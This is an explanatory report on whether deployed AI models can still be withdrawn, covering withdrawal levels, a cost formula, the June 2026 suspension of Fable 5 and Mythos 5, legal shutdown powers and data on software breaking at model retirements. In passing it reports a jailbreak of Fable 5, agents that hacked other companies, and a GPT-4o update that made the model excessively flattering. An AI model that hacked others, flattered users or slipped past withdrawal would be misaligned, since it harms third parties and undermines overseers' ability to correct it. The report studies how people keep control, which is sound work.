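# Measuring whether deployed AI models can still be withdrawn

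## What withdrawing a deployed AI model means

A deployed AI model is one that people or software outside its development team are using for real work, such as answering customers, writing code or sorting intelligence reports. Withdrawing it means taking it out of use for some or all of those users. Companies do this routinely. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, says it has announced the end of most models around a year after releasing them. In these planned withdrawals, users get a successor model and some weeks to prepare. A sudden withdrawal, or one that leaves no successor, is harder, and it gets harder as more work comes to depend on the model. Eventually, withdrawing the model may cause more disruption than anyone is willing to accept, even if it can still be switched off.

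The ability to withdraw a model matters because much safety planning relies on fixing mistakes after release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued that tests before release will miss some dangers because the tests are immature, some problems appear only when a model meets other systems and hostile users, and later inventions can make a model more capable than the one its developer tested. They proposed a range of responses, including blocking individual users, capping use, filtering outputs and pulling the model from the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar strategy. The company thinks that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to misuse, so it adds monitoring that should detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. Most such measures stop well short of withdrawal,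 but a plan that falls back on withdrawal when they fail assumes that someone could still carry it out. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before much other software had come to depend on either.

### How a model reaches its users

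A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights and sell access. A company that runs a model and sells access to it is called a provider. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their plan only for cases where the developer or another supplier still controls access to the model. They considered the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for published weights.

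Providers release a model as a series of fixed versions, usually with a date in the name. People mostly use a version through a chat product such as ChatGPT, while software uses it through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The application sends a text and the name of a version, and receives a text in return. Some applications do little more than add a set of instructions, the prompt, to the user's question. Others are agents, which take actions through software tools with access that someone has granted them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, since the software around the model supplies the tools, the memory and the opportunity to continue with less supervision. Withdrawing the model does not remove those tools or the passwords stored for them.

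Providers use "deprecation" for the announcement that a version will end and "retirement" for the date on which requests to it start to fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to a retired model on the company's own API returns a "not found" error, and customers get at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, though preview versions may get as little as two weeks, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, so retirement does not mean deletion.

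A model may be withdrawn in some places before others. Cloud companies that resell access can set their own end dates, and under the terms in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which cover Amazon's cloud, a private arrangement with the provider can keep a version running past its official end. A developer can also withdraw its own model in stages. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and that nothing would change in the API for the time being. The company later set 14 January 2027 as the end date for two of the model's API versions, eleven months after the ChatGPT date.

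### Five levels of withdrawal

Withdrawals differ most in what is left to do the work afterwards, the fallback. Five levels, in rising order of difficulty, cover the range.

| Level | What the user gives up | What does the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move to the successor | One model version | The provider's next version |
| 2. Return to an earlier version | The current version | The provider's previous version |
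| 3. Change provider | Every model from one company | A comparable model from another company |
| 4. Do without the most capable models | The strongest models, whoever makes them | Weaker models |
| 5. Do the work without AI | All models | Older software, or people |

The level of withdrawal depends largely on the reason for it. A fault in a single version requires switching to the next version or back to the previous one. Going back doesn't help if earlier versions may share the fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing previous versions along with the current one. A dispute with the provider requires changing providers. If the danger comes from an ability that all the strongest models have, switching from one company's model to another's doesn't remove it.

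Most of the evidence comes from level 1. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The median change added six lines of code for applications that only send prompts, 63 for agents, and 693 for applications built on a fine-tuned model, one given extra training for a particular task. Only 62 changes involved fine-tuned models, which need more code because the extra training does not carry over to the replacement. These counts leave out testing and any lost work, so the true effort was larger. Still, moving to the successor was a small job for the great majority of these projects.

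Those figures don't show that the same projects could leave their provider. Of the 2,236 changes in Kim's data that named a destination, only 8% went to a different company. The rest are almost no evidence about level 3. Ease at one level is generally poor evidence about the next, because each level removes the fallback that made the previous one easy.

Level 2 depends on the provider's goodwill. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred its conversational style. When OpenAI finally removed it, 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day. OpenAI could restore the model because it still had it and was willing to run it. A customer whose software calls a retired version cannot restore that version, even if the provider has stored the weights.

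The best-known case at level 3 is the US Department of Defense. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. News that the Pentagon had stopped, and had been forced to switch to other companies' models, came only in early October, in a BBC story that Prensa Libre published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was more than seven months after the presidential order, even though rival suppliers were available.

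Level 4 has had one partial trial. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer. The trial was partial because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept running, so customers lost much less than they would have if all the most capable models had been withdrawn.

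The evidence for level 5 comes mostly from accidental outages and short bans. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study that compared the output of Italian GitHub users in the four days before and after Italy banned ChatGPT, and found no significant overall change in quantity or quality. These results offer only limited reassurance, because outages end, four days is too short for a backlog to build up or a missing skill to show, and the Italian ban covered a single product.

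If we take the evidence at face value, those workers had an easier time at level 5 than the Pentagon had at level 3. The levels therefore rank difficulty only for one user at one time, and a higher level can be easier for one user than a lower level is for another.

### Power, cost and residue

"Can this model still be withdrawn?" contains three separate questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

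Power is about who can stop the model, and for whom. European law, as set out by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A deployer can stop its own use, and a provider that has kept the weights to itself can stop everyone's. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Everyday usage calls both withdrawal, and this wider sense is more useful because thousands of offices may still be running a model that no one new can buy.

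Cost is about what happens to the work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps its legal authority and its physical access to a system, and still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They list six things on which the practical ability to intervene depends:

- locating the harmful process
- observing what it does
- having the authority to act
- being able to isolate the relevant parts
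- how far important functions depend on the system
- whether an independent fallback exists

They give no scale for any of the six, so the list is useful as a set of reminders but can't be used to rank deployments. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. This definition fits here better than the speculative model around it, and it makes irreversibility a matter of degree. An example of the political cost came in June 2026, when Anthropic complied with the government's order but cited the number of users in its objection, saying that a narrow flaw should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

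Residue is whatever remains after the model has stopped. Other people may still have copies of the weights. The model's outputs remain in code, documents and decisions, and an agent's access stays open until somebody closes it. People also don't immediately regain skills they lost over years of using the model. Sienicki and Sienicki write that stopping the source may prevent further damage while earlier consequences remain. Clearing up the residue is a separate task, called correction, which can fail even when withdrawal succeeds.

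### Time and cost as measures

Two of the measures are lengths of time. One, time to withdraw, runs from the decision to withdraw a model to the last request it answers. It was very short for Anthropic in June 2026, which received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access. For the Pentagon, it was over seven months. A provider closing a service has a very different job from a customer removing a model from its own systems, so any figure for time to withdraw needs to include who was withdrawing the model.

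Time to recover runs from that last request until the fallback works as well as it ever will, which may be worse than before. It is much harder to observe than the other measure because many interruptions end before the fallback reaches that point. Fable 5 was back on 1 July, a day after the government lifted its order, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Customers had gone without it for less than three weeks, and many may have waited for it to return.

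The third measure, the withdrawal cost W, puts the losses together:

W = S + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_R) + L

S is the switching cost, the one-off expense of rewriting, testing, hiring and retraining to move to the fallback. Each d is the value of the output lost on one day, counted from the first day without the model to day R, when recovery is complete. L is the lasting loss, which covers everything still missing after day R. An analyst has to state the period L covers, because even a small daily loss grows without limit if the period has no end. Some lasting losses are hard to price. For example, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points to the conflict between shutting a model down and keeping it stable for researchers, who cannot repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available.

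Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 1,000 claims a day, each worth $10 to the company after expenses. The model disappears overnight and staff take over. Hiring and training them costs $40,000. They process 600 claims a day for the first ten working days, a loss of $4,000 a day, and 800 a day for the next twenty, a loss of $2,000 a day, so each period costs $40,000. They then settle at 950 claims a day, and the missing 50 cost $500 a day, or $110,000 over the remaining 220 working days of the year. W is therefore $230,000. The switching cost, which is the hiring and training, is about a sixth of W, though it is the item most likely to appear in a budget.

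If a successor version had been available, the same insurer might have lost one day's claims, worth $10,000, and spent $2,000 on software changes, for a W of $12,000. With two months' notice, it could have made those changes in advance and paid only the $2,000. Notice reduces the daily losses but does much less to reduce L, which depends on how good the fallback can become. Whether either sum is worth paying depends on the harm of leaving the model in place.

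Adding up such figures across companies understates the cost to an economy when many companies lose the same model at once. An insurer that loses its model alone can hire temporary staff or buy capacity from a rival provider. If every insurer loses the same model in the same week, they all compete for the same staff and computers, so each one's W is higher than it would have been alone.

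## Legal and technical powers to switch a model off

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can disable it by making its servers reject any request that names the model. The weights stay in storage, so the provider can restore the model by reversing the change.

The effect of withdrawing a model depends on how users reach it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, software that called it through the API got the same "not found" error as for a retired model, with a message recommending the older Opus 4.8. A program with no plan for the error would have stopped. In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter about Anthropic's products, so a person chatting might have noticed only a different model name on the screen.

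Cloud companies that resell a model control their own customers' access to it, so the provider has to ask each company to cut off access. In a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions". GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day and kept the other Claude models running. Customers then have to find the model in their own systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to check internal tools, agents and routing rules. It also warned that some software adopts a provider's newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone having chosen it.

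### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and resells its models. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary.

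The government first tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the models without a formal order. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said hours of talks early on 12 June had failed to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic kept them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model and threatening civil and criminal penalties.

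The best timing of the shutdown comes from Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and who posted the log on a blog. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and the first error at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter. Willison's access therefore took about a minute at most to shut off. The preceding hours presumably went on legal advice, preparation and contact with resellers. AWS posted its notice at 9:26 p.m., according to the timestamp in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

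The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or network address suggests where someone is but doesn't prove citizenship. Business customers make checking harder, because their software may pass on requests from thousands of employees and clients whom the provider never sees. Anthropic could have been penalised for each mistake, and it avoided that risk by disabling the models for everyone.

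A provider can withdraw a model from only some users if the order identifies them by something the provider already records. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company from an earlier Mythos model, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. It could do this because it had given Mythos to a list of named organisations. Blocking a whole country is possible but less reliable. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian network addresses, but anyone could get around the block with software that disguised their location.

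On 26 June the government allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed off. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July. Anthropic said the cloud versions would follow as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable 5 working on Amazon's service on 1 July.

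Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic supported its objection to the order with tests in which weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

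The episode is good evidence that a provider can stop a hosted model worldwide within an evening. It is much weaker evidence of how much a withdrawal disrupts customers, because they had had only three days to build on Fable 5. Most could go back to whatever they had used before. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes how Anthropic had designed Fable 5 from the start to pass blocked questions to Opus 4.8, so a fallback was already in place. A model withdrawn after three years would have far more software built around it, and its predecessor might no longer be running.

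In this episode, Anthropic refused a request but obeyed an order a few hours later, so its speed depended on the government's legal power to compel it.

### What the law allows

The June letter used a procedure in export law that lets the Commerce Department inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

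It isn't clear that the law extends that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. It also argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or code, so it is a considerable stretch to say that anything has been exported. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. The government lifted the controls a week later. These doubts did not slow the shutdown, because a company facing criminal penalties has strong reasons to comply first and argue afterwards.

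Other US powers are slower or weaker. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can require a company to delete models as part of a settlement. It did this in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial-recognition models on users' pictures. Such orders follow an investigation, so they are of little use in an emergency.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training, and to write down the conditions for using it. The requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no developer had to show that its switch worked. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year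 later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

The EU has the most explicit power. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The official text marks no change to this article from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on schedule on 2 August.

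Article 93 sets no deadline. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can offer to reduce the risk in some other way, and the Commission can make that offer binding. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the procedural rules would have let the Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. The final rules came into force on 10 August. The summary in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers access to models, independent experts, written observations and time limits, but it doesn't mention interim measures, so it would be unwise to count on them.

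So far the Commission has publicly used only gentler powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) treats this remark as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that conduct, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

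### What contracts allow

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), most agreements with AI providers contain broad terms that allow the provider to suspend service for regulatory compliance. A provider can rely on such a term as soon as it receives an order. The law firm urges customers to find out what remedies, if any, they would have.

Customers' rights work on a much longer timescale. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* recommends a fixed transition period, help with the move at agreed rates, and "run-off" support, which keeps the old service running while the customer sets up a replacement. It also recommends that customers be able to take their prompts, test data and logs with them. Its checklist covers what a company would need in order to switch providers in 90 to 180 days. That is a sensible period for an ordinary commercial switch,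 and financial regulators ask banks for similar exit plans. These terms would not have helped on 12 June, because run-off support cannot oblige a provider to keep serving a model that a government has ordered it to stop serving. The checklist also doesn't include a trial switch, so a company could complete it without testing its exit.

### Graded responses

Withdrawal is the most drastic of the responses that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. They drew on incident response in cybersecurity, where a team prepares a plan, watches for trouble, acts, and then restores the service and learns from what happened. They recommended that developers keep control of access to their models, maintain a team with ready-made plans, and get customers to accept in advance that access may be restricted. They also wanted developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common approach so that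 companies would not each have to improvise.

Parts of the proposal now exist. Customer agreements contain suspension clauses that do roughly what it called for. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, commits its signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its risks become unacceptable. After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The draft does not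 set a score at which the company would withdraw a model.

Anthropic's safety framework was once more definite. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, said that if the company could not protect a model adequately even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. The company has since revised the policy. In the June shutdown, Anthropic was acting under an outside order and thought its safeguards were adequate, so the shutdown did not test that promise.

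Developers sometimes reverse a release on their own initiative. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of an update that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said the full rollback took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. The rollback took much longer than Anthropic's shutdown, probably because OpenAI had to keep serving its users while it changed the model.

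Withdrawing a model may take less time than preparing a milder response. Anthropic could refuse all requests to Fable 5 within hours, but a classifier had to be trained and tested before the model could return. If a provider has no such classifier ready when a fault appears, withdrawal may be the only response it can carry out the same day.

### Measuring the power to withdraw

Time from order to shutdown is the easiest indicator to collect, provided that everyone measures between the same two events. For Fable 5 it was 4 hours and 38 minutes from the letter, but almost nine hours from the 1 p.m. phone call. Both figures are worth recording because the difference is the time spent deciding whether to comply. The measurement should end when the last access route closes, including every cloud reseller. Willison's script tested only one account on Anthropic's own API, so the time for all routes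 may be longer.

A second indicator is the narrowest scope that a provider can manage within a stated time, such as an hour. Can it cut off one account, one organisation, one country or one type of use? Two error rates show how well it does so:

- overblocking: the share of the people cut off whom the order did not cover
- leakage: the share of the people covered by the order who can still use the model

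In June, leakage through official channels was close to zero, but overblocking equalled the share of users who were US citizens or permanent residents. If that share was 40%, then 40% of the people who lost access were not covered by the order. By contrast, Italy's block in 2023 left most other countries unaffected, but anyone who could disguise their location could still get access.

The third indicator is the date of the last rehearsal. Routine retirements give staff some regular practice at turning off a model name. Anthropic, for example, retired two older models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, on 15 June, three days after the Fable shutdown. But a planned retirement doesn't test whether staff can reach every reseller on a Friday night, or cut off one group of users without affecting the rest. A proper drill would be unannounced and timed, and would end with a check for leakage. Anthropic and AWS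 can give 12 June 2026 as their date for a complete shutdown, but Anthropic has none for a shutdown by nationality because it had to disable the models for everyone.

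## What happens to software when a model version is retired

Emergency shutdowns like the one in June 2026 are rare, but providers retire old model versions every few weeks. The announcements, dates and code changes for these planned retirements are public, so they are the best evidence available on what happens to software when it loses a model.

The effect of retiring a model version depends on the kind of model name an application sends with its requests. A dated name such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 refers to one fixed version, and software that uses it is "pinned" to that version. Developers pin a version so the application keeps behaving as it did when they tested it. The model stays the same until the retirement date, after which every request to it fails.

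An alias is a name that the provider can point at different versions over time. According to Google's release notes, the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software that used the alias kept running both times, though its developers may never have tested the new model. Some undated names end with a version instead of moving to a new one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the plain name gpt-4 with the June 2023 version, and both ended on the same day.

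In an ordinary retirement, the provider announces a date, recommends a replacement and emails the customers who are using the model. The old version works normally during the notice period, while developers are supposed to change the model name, test the application and release the update. Some developers never see the email. Kim found several projects whose developers learned of a retirement from the error it caused, and points out that the email goes to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor.

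Google has started to reroute requests for some retired models instead of rejecting them. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began passing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 1 December it started rerouting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash too, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. Rerouting avoids the "not found" error, but it turns a pinned name into an alias, and customers pay the new model's price. Rerouted requests can also fail, because the replacements for the 2.5 models reject some settings that the older models accepted. An application that still sends those settings needs a code change anyway.

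### Notice periods and model lifetimes

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three times Anthropic's minimum of 60 days. For specialised variants, such as models built for coding agents, OpenAI's minimum is three months. Anthropic partly makes up for its shorter notice by publishing an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Google Cloud announces a retirement date only once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before retirement. Dates can differ even between Google's platforms. A customer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, pointed out that one platform listed 20 October 2026 for that model while the other had announced no date.

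Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025. Every retirement it has scheduled since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, which is at or near its minimum.

OpenAI appears to have broken its own six-month notice rule for GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026 it announced that two dated versions of GPT-4o would leave the API on 14 January 2027, 92 days later, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The rule has an exception for safety and compliance, but OpenAI cites neither. The three-month rule for specialised variants doesn't seem to apply, because these are general-purpose models and don't resemble the examples OpenAI gives. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have announced the retirements earlier, since none of them are on the August version of its list. Two weeks before the GPT-4o notice, it had given GPT-5.1 the full six months. Some customers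 may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, though they have to ask the sales team.

Google's assurances have also been short-lived. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but wrote that they were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated two of them on 2 November and started rerouting their traffic 29 days later.

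The providers' tables also let us calculate how long a version lasts. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the start dates below come from the model names and can differ from the release dates by some weeks.

| Model version | Start | End | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
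| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
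| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (rerouted) | 8 weeks |

Kim cites industry trackers that put current lifetimes at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. OpenAI's model lifetimes have shortened, but most of the newer versions in the table lasted a year or slightly more. Google's rerouted models are the exception. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash while it was still on an introductory price that was due to run until the end of December. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, will last nine weeks if Google reroutes it on 15 December as planned. A company that takes three months to test a new model could not finish testing either one before it was gone.

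### How applications cope with a retirement

Kim provides the fullest evidence of what developers do when a model is retired. Kim collected 22,555 code changes, called commits, from 17,703 public projects on GitHub. Each commit has a date and a short message. Kim kept the 5,139 commits whose messages named a model or service with an official end date and described a move away from it. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

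Keyword searches return many false matches. Two researchers in Kim's group separately read a sample of 300 commits and agreed that only 62% were migrations. Many of the others only updated documentation or lists of models. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them, so the raw share of migrations that came after shutdown, 72%, was too low. Kim's corrected estimate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. Because the correction adds ten percentage points, the estimate depends heavily on those 300 readings, though the two readers agreed closely on most questions.

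The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Of the late ones, only 9% arrived within a week and 27% within a month.

A migration made after shutdown doesn't prove that anything broke. The readers classed 40% of the genuine post-shutdown migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no failure mentioned, and 14% as tidying up. Some projects had probably stopped using the model earlier, and others may have had no users to notice a failure. Since 82% of migrations came after shutdown, roughly a third of all migrations were probably repairs made after the fact, which is a safer figure for breakage than 82%. Some software certainly did break. In the week after Anthropic shut down each of three models at about 60 days' notice, developers made fixes at 25 times the weekly rate of the previous two months.

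Longer notice seems to help, though less reliably than the averages suggest. After correction, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Kim's figures for individual retirements, which are uncorrected, vary widely.

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
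| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim fitted a statistical model to the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements. In the corrected version, the odds of a late migration are proportional to the notice period raised to the power −1.36, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by about 0.39. If 89% of migrations are late (odds of about 8 to 1), doubling the notice would reduce that to about 76% (about 3 to 1).

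Much of this pattern comes from one case, the Assistants API. It was a way of building applications rather than a model, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have pushed developers to plan ahead regardless of the notice. Without it, the table shows only a weak relationship between the length of notice and late migration. Among retirements with six months' notice, the share of migrations that were late ranged from 59% to 97%. A year may well be better than 60 days, but there is only one good example of a firm one-year deadline.

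How firm the retirement date is may also matter. Google published an earliest possible end date for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released the model, then moved the firm date from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers migrated 23 to 29 projects a week from February to July, with no rush before the deadline or surge in repairs after it. Kim couldn't tell whether Google had shut the model down gradually or these projects depended on it less.

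When applications did fail, most failed visibly, with an error and a feature that stopped working. In 8% of the genuine migrations that the readers examined, the application failed silently, catching the error and returning something else, such as an apology, an empty result or made-up demonstration data. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Silent failures make a withdrawal harder to measure because the application appears to be running, and its users may act on the output. In other cases, the developer changed the model name correctly, but the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted.

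The repair was usually small, and in 93% of migrations developers only replaced the old model name with a new one. In 94% of the projects, developers had written the model name into the program code instead of a settings file, and in a quarter of migrations they had to change it in three or more files. An abstraction layer, software that sits between an application and several providers, lets developers change models in one place, but someone still has to notice that a change is needed. The 3% of projects that already had an abstraction layer were about as late to migrate as the others.

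This shows why the switching cost S is a poor guide to the whole withdrawal cost W. Changing a few lines might take an hour, but the application may be broken for weeks first, and the lost output can be worth far more than the programmer's time. Many projects on GitHub that stay broken for 39 days are probably not worth much to anyone. Projects with over 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, were just as late, but this doesn't settle whether the broken projects mattered, because popularity among programmers is weak evidence that a business relies on the software.

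Projects that reported a breakage were no more likely than other projects to leave their provider. Of all the projects that named a destination, 16% added a second provider. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements. Their migrations were late 73% of the time, both at the first retirement and at later ones. The later fixes did come sooner, a median of 22 days after shutdown compared with 45. With so few projects, Kim could rule out only a large improvement. Still, getting through one retirement is weak evidence that a company will be ready for the next.

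This evidence covers only public code whose authors mentioned the retired model by name. Large companies keep most of their code private and often employ people to watch for retirement announcements, so they may do better. Projects that broke and were abandoned have no migration to count. These two gaps bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

A much bigger test came on 23 October 2026, too late for Kim's analysis, when OpenAI shut down the original GPT-4, the last GPT-3.5 Turbo models and several early reasoning models, such as o1, after six months' notice. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted seventeen model names on the shutdown list, including fine-tuned versions. Customers who had fine-tuned one of these models had to train a replacement, but OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning. It had already stopped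 accepting training jobs from most customers, and the rest lose access on 6 January 2027.

Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* on 27 October that the shutdown had gone ahead. There doesn't seem to be a public count of what broke, and it may be too early for one. If developers behaved as they did in Kim's data, fewer than 55% of the late fixes would have arrived by early December. The next large retirements are GPT-5 and o3, due on 11 December, and GPT-4o, due in January. Some of the people affected may not know that they use these models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that their plugins may run on GPT-4o mini.

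### When the successor is worse at some tasks

An application that is running again may still do some tasks worse than before. Few developers check for this, and only 4.5% of the commits Kim matched mentioned a test suite for the model's answers.

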